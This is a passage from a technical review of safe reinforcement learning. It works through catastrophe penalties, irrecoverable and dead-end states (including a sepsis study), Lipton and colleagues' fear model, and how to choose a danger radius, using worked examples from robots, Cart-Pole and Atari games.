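Thomas and colleagues wanted to know how heavily to penalise catastrophes so that an optimal policy would also avoid irrecoverable states. They assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, catastrophe must follow within some horizon H*. For a car, H* is at most the time it takes to stop. In the example above, H* is 4, because a car in an irrecoverable state that brakes all the way still hits the pedestrian by the fourth step.

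They alter the MDP so that an agent that enters C stays there and receives −M at every step from then on. (They write C for the penalty.) The best that an unsafe action can do is to earn the highest reward, r_max, for H* steps before the penalties begin:

[ r_max (1 − γ^H*) − M γ^H* ] / (1 − γ)

The worst that a safe action can do is to earn the lowest reward, r_min, forever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

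M > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.106 per step for H* = 10 and 1.73 per step for H* = 100. A single penalty on entering C would have to exceed 10.6 and 173, respectively. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, reaching about 23,000 per step for H* = 1,000.

This derivation is one step short because it measures H* from the irrecoverable state and omits the reward for the action that takes the agent there. In the corridor, H* is 1 for X, so the formula requires a penalty of just over 0.0101. But an agent that goes forward at E might earn 1 there and another 1 at X before the penalties begin, and only a penalty of over 0.0203 outweighs both. Replacing H* with H* + 1 corrects the formula and raises the earlier figures to 0.117 and 1.76.

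The agent also needs to know where its actions lead. Thomas and colleagues consider a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. An agent that values each action by the worst state in the set never overestimates the action's value, so any action still worth at least r_min / (1 − γ) must be safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this threshold.

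Their untested extension to random transitions is less successful. They call a state p-irrecoverable if even the best policy eventually enters C with probability at least p. They then assume that any p-irrecoverable choice leads to C within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they also say that q cannot exceed p, so when rewards are between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies the formula.

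Discounting can make the expected penalty lower for the riskier of two actions. Suppose one action has a 9% chance of immediate catastrophe, and another has an 11% chance of catastrophe 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the later penalty counts for only 37% of its size, so the riskier action's expected penalty is about 4% of the full penalty, compared with 9% for the other action. Making the penalty larger only widens the difference. The penalty can still favor safe actions when unsafe ones are much riskier, because the unsafe actions' expected penalty can then be higher even after discounting.

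### The robot experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A catastrophe meant falling or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. They left out the usual reward for staying upright, so that the task reward would not already encode safety.

The method trains several neural networks on all the data so far to predict the next state. It then simulates H steps ahead from states the robot has visited, and learns from the real and simulated steps together. It calculates the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far.

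Averaged over five runs, the method earned returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safe learners, with a fraction of their violations. Without the penalty, it learned about as fast but had more violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed progress on the task.

The researchers tried horizons of 5 and 10, found 10 slightly better and used it for every robot. They did not measure H*, and this result is weak evidence about it, because the learned values can carry a penalty back over more steps than the simulation covers. A horizon of 10 could therefore work even if a fall takes longer. Their guarantee does not cover these experiments, because the theory requires using the worst of the networks' predictions and they used the average. Using the worst prediction made the robots too cautious to explore well.

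*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) later used the same penalty formula without the model. Its agent also loses part of its reward whenever a network estimates that failure is likely, so it starts losing reward before a catastrophe occurs. In seven simulated robot tasks, the agent had considerably fewer violations than six other methods.

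### Reading irrecoverability from a value function

Tan and colleagues detect irrecoverable states without a model by training an agent on a different reward. The agent gets 1 for every safe step, and the episode ends when it enters C. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth 1 / (1 − γ), or 100. They give the value of a state that is k-irrecoverable, and no sooner, as

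(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

For k = 10 this is 9.56. (Under their own reward rule the step into C earns nothing, so the exact value is 8.65.) If every irrecoverable state fails within 10 steps, any threshold between 9.56 and 100 separates these states from the safe ones. Because this gap is wide, some threshold would still work even if every learned value were wrong by up to 45.

The gap narrows as the delay grows. By the same formula, a state doomed to fail in 100 steps is worth 63.4, and one doomed to fail in 500 steps is worth 99.3, almost the same as a safe state. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 50, which would miss any failure that the agent can put off for about 70 steps. They assume deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the value combines the probability of failure with its delay, so L would have a value of 50, about the same as a state where failure is certain but 70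 steps away.

The researchers tested the idea on Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task. An ordinary DQN scored an average of 493 out of 500, but its value function met the conditions for a valid safety test in only 48% of sampled states. When they used it to veto the actions of an agent moving at random, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps. The values were good enough in the states that a skilled player visits but poor elsewhere, which is where a safety test has to work.

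The researchers limited the network's output to the possible range of 0 to 100 and trained it directly on examples of unsafe states, whose value they knew to be 0. Together with varied starting positions, these changes raised validity to nearly 100%, but the best version still did not prevent every failure.

The test also has to use values for the right policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a learner driver who has driven off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, although the learner could practise there safely with an expert ready to take over. They therefore train a recovery policy whose only aim is safety and judge each action by how safe that policy would be afterwards. They prove that this allows at least as much exploration as judging actions by the agent's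 own policy. The benefit depends on the recovery policy being as good as the test assumes.

### Dead ends in intensive care

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It defines a medical dead end as a state from which death is certain whatever treatments follow. The definition sets no limit on how long death takes, so N would be a dead end.

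Their method learns two value functions. One works like Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function and gives the probability of death after each treatment, assuming the best possible later care. In a dead end, this probability is 1 for every treatment. The other gives the highest achievable probability of recovery and serves as a check. They use the estimates to rule treatments out rather than to recommend the best one. If a treatment leaves at least an 80% chance of death even with the best later care, a policy may choose it at most 20% of the time under their rule.

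The researchers applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients in the MIMIC-III hospital database, of whom 1,881 died. Each record contained 44 measurements for each four-hour step. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. They trained the networks on three quarters of the patients and reported results for 2,660 held-out patients who survived and 282 who died.

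| Red flag | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| On the patient's state, 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| On the treatment given, 24 hours before the end | Over 12% | 0.6% |
| On the patient's state for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Survivors far outnumbered the patients who died, so even tiny false alarm rates could make survivors a sizable share of those flagged. If the 48-hour rates applied to everyone in the test group, about 8 of the flagged patients would have died and 5 would have survived. A flag that lasted over 8 hours was more informative, with about 92 deaths and 13 survivors.

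The flags are also much looser than the definition. A red flag required an estimated probability of death of only 25%, whereas the definition requires 100%. The researchers also used the median estimate across the 25 treatments, because the estimate for the best one was unreliable. They warn that even a red flag doesn't mean a patient has reached a dead end in the mathematical sense, so the flags can fail to distinguish a sicker patient from one who can't be saved.

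The records are not enough to distinguish these cases, because they show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. Some recorded deaths also followed a decision to withdraw care, so they may partly reflect the doctors' judgement that nothing more could help. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag. Those who died and those who lived had looked similar until the flag, and the estimates began to fall 4 to 8 hours before it, when treatments with better estimated values were available. This suggests that some of the deaths were avoidable, but the researchers had no data from a second hospital and had not asked clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

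The idea has since spread further in robotics. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced dead ends to robot control, also cite a risk-sensitive version of the medical method that can warn of danger earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accepts a state if a learned model, which also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts that a backup policy can very probably return the system to a known safe region.

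Wang and Zhang, like Fatemi and colleagues, learn only from recorded data. They train a new classifier in each round of their search. A recorded step counts as a good example if it caused no violation and ended in a state that the previous round had kept. Because the labels are always 0 or 1, the effect of a failure does not shrink with distance as it does in a discounted value. However, a state removed by mistake is never restored, and its removal may cause the states before it to be removed too. The method therefore keeps any state from which the records show a long enough safe run. On 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, it met the safety limit every time and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Their proof that the learned sets are correct assumes deterministic transitions, so it would not extend to patients.

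### Whether a large penalty makes danger states unnecessary

If the right penalty on C is enough to keep an optimal policy out of irrecoverable states, marking any other state may be wasted effort. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a well-chosen reward for unsafe endings can achieve safety by itself. Their "Minmax penalty" replaces the reward for ending in C with anything below

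min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / K }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability K measures how much the agent's choices matter. It is the smallest nonzero difference between two policies in the probability of a safe ending. With rewards between −1 and 1, a diameter of 20 and a controllability of 0.5, the reward for an unsafe ending must be below −80.

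Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that such a penalty makes every optimal policy as safe as possible, and that any milder one makes every optimal policy unsafe. The second claim is false. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe goal with a reward of 1 and an unsafe ending, where ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1. D and K are both 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −1. But an optimal agent would choose the safe goal even if the unsafe ending gave −0.5. The formula therefore gives a cautious penalty that can be larger than necessary.

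Since D and K are hard to measure, the researchers' algorithm uses the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles. Three existing methods, two of them designed to limit violations, earned high returns but kept crashing fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty crashed far less often, though its returns were somewhat lower. The researchers acknowledge that very large penalties slow learning and that their theory covers only catastrophes that end the episode.

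These results concern what an optimal agent would do, and a learner that has forgotten its catastrophes is not optimal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues mention Lipton and colleagues' fear model but do not compare their method with it, so their experiments do not test the argument about forgetting.

Marking irrecoverable states does not solve the problem of forgetting either. The agent receives a penalty at X only after entering X, when the catastrophe is already certain, whereas a penalty at E can correct the agent while it still has time to turn back. To benefit from knowing that X is irrecoverable, the agent has to recognise at E that going forward leads to X, which requires a model or an accurate value for that action.

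A model can help prevent forgetting, because it can keep generating simulated catastrophes after real ones have become rare. Thomas and colleagues' networks could do this because they were trained on all past data. But learning a model safely has its own requirements. Luo and Ma found that earlier safe learners, which had to experience unsafe states to learn what was unsafe, needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. Their own method had no unsafe runs, but it had to start with a policy already known to be safe and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates.

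Human labels can take the place of a model when mistakes do little harm. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained robot arms that could push an object off a table, after which a person had to put it back. Once a state is irreversible, so are all the states that follow it until the reset. A person labeling a recording can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search, which takes about 14 checks for 10,000 steps. On the harder tasks, the robots needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

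Xie and colleagues penalise the agent from the moment it can no longer get back, so their penalty only has to be slightly worse than the lowest ordinary reward. Similarly, in Thomas and colleagues' calculation, starting the penalties on entry to an irrecoverable state instead of C would lower the required penalty for H* = 100 from 1.76 per step to about 0.01. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) also note in *Viability of Future Actions* that penalising unviable states earlier lowers the penalty needed. Marking these states is therefore useful even for a designer who relies on penalties.

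Many current learners, including Thomas and colleagues' robots, get a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Massiani and colleagues also show that with this bonus, no finite penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe action to exactly zero, although a large enough one makes the most likely action safe.

The same study counts the actions in each state that keep the agent viable, which gives some warning before none are left. In the corridor this number is 2 at H and R, 1 at E and 0 at X. A designer who marked states with only one viable action as dangerous would include E, where a penalty can still change what happens next.

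## Whether an optimal policy keeps away from danger states

A penalty at E can keep a learner that is drifting towards C from reaching it, but it also reduces the reward a good policy receives on every visit to E, including worthwhile visits. Lipton and colleagues assume that an optimal policy rarely visits E, and the March 2018 version of their paper includes a theorem about how little the penalty then lowers the return.

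### What the penalty can cost

Theorem 1 compares two policies. The first, π*, is optimal for the original reward r. The second, π̃, is optimal for the penalised reward r − λF, where F is the fear model's score and λ is the penalty weight. The fear model is perfect here: F is 0 outside the danger states and at most 1 inside them. Let J(π) be the average reward per step that a policy earns before the penalty, and J_F(π) the average after it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π* spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, then

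J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The proof takes three steps. First, π* pays at most λ on each visit to a danger state and nothing elsewhere, so

J_F(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε

Second, π̃ is the best policy for the penalised reward, so it does at least as well there as π*:

J_F(π̃) ≥ J_F(π*)

Third, the penalty is never negative, so removing it cannot lower the average:

J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃)

Chaining the three inequalities gives the theorem. If an optimal policy spends 1% of its time in danger states and λ is 0.5, the penalty reduces its average reward per step by at most 0.005. The last step of Lipton and colleagues' proof requires F to be exactly 1 on every danger state, but the argument above does not.

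The October 2017 theorem covered only optimal policies that never enter a danger state. In that case ε is 0 and the penalty does not reduce the policy's return. The 2018 theorem is more useful because it still applies when an optimal policy makes a few visits to danger states. It also holds for every optimal policy, so if there are several, the designer can use the one with the lowest visit rate.

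A further result follows if F is exactly 1 on danger states and 0 elsewhere. Let ε now be the exact visit rate of π*, and ε̃ that of π̃. The second step becomes

J(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ J(π*) − λε

which rearranges to

λ(ε − ε̃) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̃) ≥ 0

The last inequality holds because π* is optimal for the original reward. So the new policy visits danger states no more often than the old one, and it loses at most λ of the original reward for each unit of reduction in the visit rate. With graded scores, this guarantee applies to the average score instead of the visit rate, so an agent could spend less time in states that score 0.9 and more in states that score 0.2.

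The visit rate can be a share of all time or of discounted time, and the choice matters for dangers that come early. Suppose a car has to spend its first ten steps on a narrow bridge and then drives on open roads forever. Its long-run visit rate to the bridge is 0, but with γ = 0.99, those ten steps make up about 9.6% of its discounted time.

### A bound for any rarely visited set

The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't depend on catastrophes or distance, so the same bound would hold if the designer penalised the agent for passing a red house, provided the optimal policy seldom passes one. The theorem therefore suggests that the penalty reduces performance only slightly, but it doesn't show that the penalty is useful. The argument for its usefulness is the earlier one that a drifting policy has to pass through the states around C before it reaches C.

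The bound also weakens as λ grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the theorem gives no information once λε reaches 1. Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40 on Adventure Seeker, so the bound gives no information there if the optimal policy spends 2.5% or more of its time in danger states.

Even at a small λ, the bound can be uninformative if rewards are sparse. A game that gives one point every 200 steps has rewards between 0 and 1, but the best possible average is 0.005 per step. With λ = 0.5 and a visit rate of 1%, the permitted loss is also 0.005, which is everything the agent could earn.

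### Gold at the edge of a cliff

The 2016 version of the paper contains a counterexample to the assumption that an optimal policy keeps away from danger states, in which a pot of gold lies near the edge of a cliff. Lipton and colleagues set this case aside because they doubt that a self-driving car ever has to come within a split-second decision of killing someone.

To represent the gold in the corridor, suppose each step at E gives a reward of 1, each step at H gives 0.4, and R gives nothing. The agent cannot stay at E, so its best policy is to alternate between E and R, which earns 0.5 per step on average, compared with 0.4 for staying at H. At radius 3, E is a danger state and R is not, so the optimal policy has a visit rate of 0.5.

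With the penalty, alternating earns (1 − λ)/2 per step, which is less than 0.4 whenever λ is above 0.2. The agent then stays at H and loses 0.1 per step, a fifth of its reward, even though the optimal policy never causes a catastrophe. The bound in Theorem 1 is tight at λ = 0.2, where the two policies tie and the bound equals the loss of 0.1. At λ = 40 the bound is 20, while the loss is still 0.1.

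The clearance of an optimal policy is the smallest step distance from C among the states it visits. Here it is 2. If the radius is no larger than the clearance, the policy visits no penalised states, so ε is 0 and the penalty does not reduce the policy's return. But at radius 2, the only danger state on the line outside C is X, where it is too late to turn back.

Clearance is the closest a policy comes to catastrophe, regardless of how often it comes that close. A drone that a gust once blows to within a step of a wall has a clearance of 1, even if it spends the rest of its time far from any wall. The visit rate is therefore a better guide to how much a penalty on danger states reduces the return, while clearance is more useful for finding a radius at which the penalty is certain not to reduce it.

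Cases like the gold do not seem unusual. Lipton and colleagues themselves describe a robot barber that receives better feedback for a closer shave, with the catastrophe "lurking just past the optimal shave", and a vehicle whose rewards rise with its speed. In both, the reward increases right up to the catastrophe. These examples show why a learner might drift into catastrophe, but they fit poorly with the assumption that a good policy stays far from it.

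The Cliff Walking example in *RL q learning*, an extract from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is the standard illustration of an optimal policy that stays close to danger. An agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each move. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The optimal policy walks right along the edge, so nearly every state on its path is one step from catastrophe. The assumption that an optimal policy keeps away from danger states fails here about as badly as it can. Even so, a penalty that shifted the agent up one row would add only two moves to its path, however long the cliff is.

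Whether an optimal policy keeps away from danger states depends on how much reward the agent loses by taking a detour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) includes a task that always places an obstacle between the agent and its goal. The best actions for the task are usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set. A low penalty for unsafe actions gave the best convergence in that task, whereas a simulated quadrotor needed a higher one. For a new problem, a designer could check whether the danger lies between the agent and its goal.

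### When the designer caps the visits

A designer can limit visits to danger states rather than assume they are rare. The usual tool is a constrained MDP, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a set limit.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy that is optimal without the cost limit would exceed the budget, then every policy that is optimal with the limit uses the whole budget. If the best permitted policy left some of the budget unused, we could blend it with the best unrestricted policy by taking a weighted average of the share of discounted time that each spends on every state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in those shares, so the blend would earn more reward than the permitted policy, and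 it would stay within the budget if the unrestricted policy had a small enough weight. The permitted policy would therefore not be the best one.

If each step in a danger state counts as 1 and every other step as 0, the budget caps the visit rate. The theorem then means that an optimal policy limited to rare visits makes exactly as many as the designer allows. In the corridor with gold at E, a cap of 10% lets the agent spend a tenth of its time at E, about another tenth at R and the rest at H. That earns close to 0.42 per step, compared with 0.4 for staying away from E, so the agent uses the whole allowance.

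The boundary in this theorem is a level of cost, not necessarily a place near a cliff. A policy could reach that limit by standing at the edge all the time or by making one visit with a very high cost. Fan and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm that deliberately raises a policy's cost when it is under the limit and lowers it when it is over. On a simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and stayed closer to the limit. Hu and colleagues also set an upper target for their driving system's average fear. If the fastest way to drive has an average fear above the target, the same reasoning suggests that the best permitted policy will have an average fear equal to the target.

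### Agents that make mistakes

In Cliff Walking, the path along the cliff edge is optimal for an agent that never slips. The learners in the textbook example chose a random action one time in ten. Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, learned the path along the edge and occasionally fell off. Sarsa, which includes the agent's own random actions in its estimates, learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. So for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, keeping away from the edge can be the better policy even without a danger penalty.

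Massiani and colleagues found something similar in agents that receive a bonus for varying their choices. On a small cliff grid, a larger bonus made the most likely route longer and moved it further from the cliff. They also gave a simulated pendulum a target angle of 40 degrees, further than its motor could safely hold, and counted any angle beyond 90 degrees as a failure. With a small bonus, the agent leaned as far towards the target as it safely could. With a larger one, it settled nearer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances, which it had not encountered in training.

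This makes the assumption more plausible for the many current learners that use such a bonus, but only because the bonus changes what counts as optimal. Keeping the extra distance lowers the return. On a simulated one-legged hopper, larger bonuses led to a slower gait, and some agents stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. A large penalty on catastrophes without the bonus leads to the best policy among the safe ones, which may well pass close to catastrophe.

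### Adventure Seeker

In Lipton and colleagues' own toy problem, the reward is the player's position on a hill, from 0 to 1, and it increases as the player approaches the edge. Each turn moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus normal noise of about the same size. They chose a radius of 5 because a player in this problem can escape with only a few turns' notice.

Because of this noise, a literal reading of the definition makes the whole hill a danger zone. The optimal policy then has a visit rate of 1, and with a penalty of 40 per turn, the best policy would be to jump off.

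A more charitable reading ignores the noise and counts moves, so the danger zone at the upper edge is everything above 0.96, where four moves to the right are enough for a fall. An optimal player always moves back towards some threshold position, and the chance of straying x moves beyond it shrinks roughly as e^(−2x). Each extra move of clearance cuts the rate of falls by a factor of about seven but lowers the reward by 0.01 per turn. If γ is 0.99, the best threshold is near 0.95. The noise then carries the player above 0.96 on roughly 14% of turns, far more than the 2.5% at which Theorem 1 becomes vacuous.

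The penalty still reduces the player's actual reward only slightly. With λ = 40 and a perfect score for the zone above 0.96, the best threshold drops to about 0.91 by the same rough calculation. The player loses around 0.04 per turn, or 4% of its reward, but falls less than once in ten million turns instead of about once in 20,000.

| | Without penalty | With penalty, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | About 0.95 | About 0.91 |
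| Share of turns above 0.96 | About 14% | Below 0.1% |
| Falls | About one in 20,000 turns | Fewer than one in ten million turns |

This fits the experiment, in which the agents with a fear model soon stopped falling. But that success does not support the assumption, because an optimal player of Adventure Seeker would probably enter the danger zone quite often. The method worked because a player that retreats a few moves down a gentle slope loses so little reward. If the reward had jumped from 0.5 to 1 at a position of 0.97, the same penalty would have halved the player's reward.

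### Whether a chicken can stay five steps from every car

The three Atari games, Freeway, Asteroids and Seaquest, are a harder test because nobody can calculate the optimal policy by hand. Lipton and colleagues kept the radius at 5 but lowered λ to 0.5. Their agents scored higher, but we can't tell from the scores how close to catastrophe a good player has to go.

In the Freeway source code of JAXAtari, a remake of Atari games for reinforcement learning research, the chicken climbs one pixel per frame through ten lanes with one car each. The cars in the two middle lanes also move one pixel per frame, and those in the outer lanes take five frames per pixel. The lanes are 16 pixels apart, but each car can hit the chicken across a band 17 pixels high, so neighbouring bands overlap and leave no safe gap between lanes. The chicken is therefore in the path of some car for 161 of the 172 pixels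 of its climb.

A chicken can be in a car's path without being a few steps away from the car. Each lane's car blocks the chicken's column only about 7% of the time and then takes at least 149 frames to return. A chicken that times its approach can therefore pass behind a car without ever having been able to reach it. It would have to give up crossing closely in front of cars, because a chicken that stopped there would be hit. If the cars arrive at random moments and the agent acts on every frame, staying five steps from every car adds something like 10 frames to each crossing and lowers the score by about 5%, so a good Freeway player could probably keep that distance and still score well.

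The answer depends on the length of a step. Atari learners commonly choose a new action every fourth frame. Four steps then cover 16 frames, in which the chicken can climb a whole lane, so it has to keep clear of cars in the neighbouring lanes as well. The same estimate then comes to about 50 frames per crossing, or more than a fifth of the score, and an optimal policy would cut in front of cars fairly often.

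At λ = 0.5, two steps in a state with a fear score of 1 cancel the point earned for a crossing. An agent that could cross only by spending many steps in such states would do better to stay at the kerb. Lipton and colleagues' agent learned to cross, which suggests either that it found clear routes or that its fear scores were well below 1 for most of the way.

It is also doubtful that a hit in Freeway is a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues describe a game that ends when the player loses the last of three lives, but according to Activision's Freeway manual, a chicken that is hit goes back one lane or to the start, depending on a switch, and "always gets up". In JAXAtari, where the game ends only when time runs out, a hit delays the chicken by about 76 frames: 24 going backwards, 28 standing still and 24 regaining lost ground. An optimal player would accept a hit if avoiding it meant waiting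 longer than that.

Seaquest is the clearest sign that an optimal policy may not keep away from danger states. The player controls a submarine, earns points by shooting fish, and loses a life by touching one or running out of oxygen. Agents with a fear model had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN early in training, but they lost this advantage as their scores rose. With λ at 0.5, a single point outweighs the penalty for one step in a danger state, so the penalty may have been too small to keep the submarine away from the fish. None of these agents was optimal, but the higher-scoring policies they found were no safer. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the improvement over the plain DQN was larger than in Seaquest.

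### Caution and gambling near the boundary

Some optimal policies move away from catastrophe by themselves. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a process whose state S is a number, such as a company's capital, with catastrophe at 0 or below. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount, while a risky one raises it with probability p and otherwise lowers it. The reward is the change in S, and the agent maximises only the expected discounted total reward.

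In one example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would always take it. The optimal policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest to catastrophe, where one loss would cause catastrophe, and the risky action in every state above them.

Those 30 states are what this report calls the danger zone at radius 2. Without any fear penalty, the optimal policy climbs out of the zone one unit at a time. It never reaches catastrophe, because a loss from 31 or above leaves it with at least 1. But it can fall back into the zone, since a loss from 31 takes it to 1, so its clearance is 1. Its long-run visit rate is still 0, because its capital grows on average and eventually stays above the zone permanently. The policy therefore satisfies the 2018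 version of the assumption ("rarely") but not the October 2017 version ("never").

When both actions lose on average, the optimal policy instead takes the riskier action near catastrophe. In another of Chen's examples, the safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50. The risky action loses 18 on average, slightly more than the safe one. Within 16 units of catastrophe, though, the safe action is certain to cause it immediately, while the risky one has a 40% chance of postponing it, so the optimal policy gambles there. Of the 495 configurations Chen tested, 69 were declining processes, and in all 69 the optimal policy gambled in the states nearest to catastrophe.

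Ruin is certain in a declining process whatever the agent does, so these catastrophes are not avoidable in Lipton and colleagues' sense, and their assumption was not meant to cover them. But a designer may not know whether the agent's process is declining. For example, a company's capital can grow for years and then start to shrink. An optimal policy that had kept well away from bankruptcy would then drift towards it and, at the end, take the gambles that a danger penalty is supposed to discourage.

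Chen's growing processes are also a favourable case for the assumption, because rewarding the agent for gaining capital rewards it for moving away from catastrophe. The Adventure Seeker, barber and gold examples instead reward the agent for getting closer to it. A table-based Q-learner recovered both of Chen's patterns from experience, and its learned values correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in growth and 1.00 in decline. Because it stored its values in a table, it could not forget the catastrophes it had stopped visiting.

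## How large the danger radius should be

The danger radius should be large enough that the penalty applies before catastrophe is certain, but small enough that it does not apply to states the agent must visit to perform well. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 for Adventure Seeker and the Atari games and 20 for Cart-Pole, which they chose partly by trial and error.

### The usable range

When transitions are deterministic, a range of usable radii follows from the definitions of step distance and irrecoverability. (This is a derivation, not a published theorem.) Let h be the largest step distance of any irrecoverable state. Suppose an agent is on its way from safety into the irrecoverable region, and let v be the last state from which it can still avoid catastrophe. The next state, u, is either irrecoverable, with a step distance of at most h, or already in C, with a distance of 0.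 One transition leads from v to u, so

d(v) ≤ h + 1

The danger set contains every state with a distance below the radius k, so a radius of at least h + 2 always includes v. The agent therefore cannot become irrecoverable without first passing through a danger state from which it can escape.

The upper limit is the optimal policy's clearance, since the policy pays no penalty at any radius up to that distance. The usable range is

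h + 2 ≤ k ≤ clearance

On the corridor's line, X is the only irrecoverable state and is one step from C, so h is 1 and the radius must be at least 3. If the best reward is at R, the agent can alternate between R and H, which gives it a clearance of 3, and 3 is the only radius that works. If the best reward is at E, as the gold was in the earlier example, the clearance is 2 and no radius works.

The braking car from earlier, with its top speed of 5 metres per step, has an h of 2 and needs a radius of at least 4. At top speed and 15 metres from the pedestrian, it is three steps from a collision and can still stop. One more step at top speed leaves it 10 metres away, too close to stop. A radius of 3 would mark only the second state. If the car's task is to stop 1 metre from the pedestrian and pick them up, its clearance is 1, and again no radius works.

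With the radius at its lower limit, the agent may pass through only one danger state before it is too late to avoid catastrophe. Each additional step of radius can add another danger state, giving the agent more chances to turn back.

A fear model needs a wider radius than this because its labels count the steps the agent actually took. If the car brakes all the way from 10 metres, it collides on the fourth step. The last state from which it could have stopped is then five steps before the collision, so a radius of 4 would label that state safe. To label it dangerous on every such run, the radius must be at least H* + 2, or 6 for this car, where H* is the longest an agent can delay an unavoidable catastrophe.

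The range helps little when transitions are random. Unbounded noise, as in Adventure Seeker, puts every state one step from catastrophe, so every policy has a clearance of at most 1.

### Cart-Pole and a walking robot

Lipton and colleagues first tried a shorter radius on Cart-Pole, with mixed results. On good runs, the agents survived for millions of steps with a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary DQN. On bad runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 only in the last five steps before a catastrophe, too late for the agent to correct its course. The researchers then widened the radius to 20 steps. A step in standard Cart-Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so five steps last 0.1 seconds and 20 last 0.4 seconds.

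In the bad runs, the radius seems to have been below the lower limit. Lipton and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally. When the radius was too small, the penalty applied only where catastrophe was inevitable, and it did not seem to help.

However, some agents did well with the shorter radius, so its length cannot fully explain the results. On the good runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the DQN learned more from scores that distinguished mild danger from imminent danger. A wider radius may help partly by producing more of these intermediate scores. A state 15 steps before a fall often resembles states from which the agent recovered, so the classifier is trained on similar states with both labels.

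With the wider radius, the labelling procedure put every state from early episodes in the danger buffer, because those episodes were shorter than 20 steps. At full strength, the penalty would have punished the agent wherever it went, so Lipton and colleagues phased it in over a million steps. As the agent improved, longer episodes began to supply safe examples.

They also noticed that, for many problems, the fear model worked best with a wider radius than prior knowledge would suggest. Cart-Pole is an extreme case. Under the standard version's equations of motion, about nine pushes in the same direction topple a pole that starts upright and at rest, and no state is much further than that from a catastrophe. So a radius of 20 steps makes the whole state space dangerous and exceeds the clearance of every possible policy.

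A fear model's radius could still work even if it is much longer than the shortest route to C, because the labels depend on what the agent does. A skilled agent doesn't push nine times in the same direction, so states with a steady pole mostly get safe labels.

If the danger radius is below the lower limit, the penalty comes too late to be of any use, whereas if it is above the clearance, the loss grows gradually, by at most λε per step according to Theorem 1. In Cart-Pole, the reward is the same for every step that the pole stays up, so an agent loses no reward by keeping it steadier than necessary.

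Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for the next H steps. Like the fear model, the network learned from labelled runs, with separate buffers for safe and unsafe states. They used its predictions to adjust the robot's actions directly instead of to reduce the reward. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes than in training.

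A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With shorter horizons, the network missed falls that took several steps to develop. At 50 steps, it was harder to train and became too cautious in unfamiliar conditions. It interfered more often, which lowered returns and sometimes made the robot fail more. A longer warning is useful only if the network can still predict accurately that far ahead.

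### Looking a few steps ahead in Atari games

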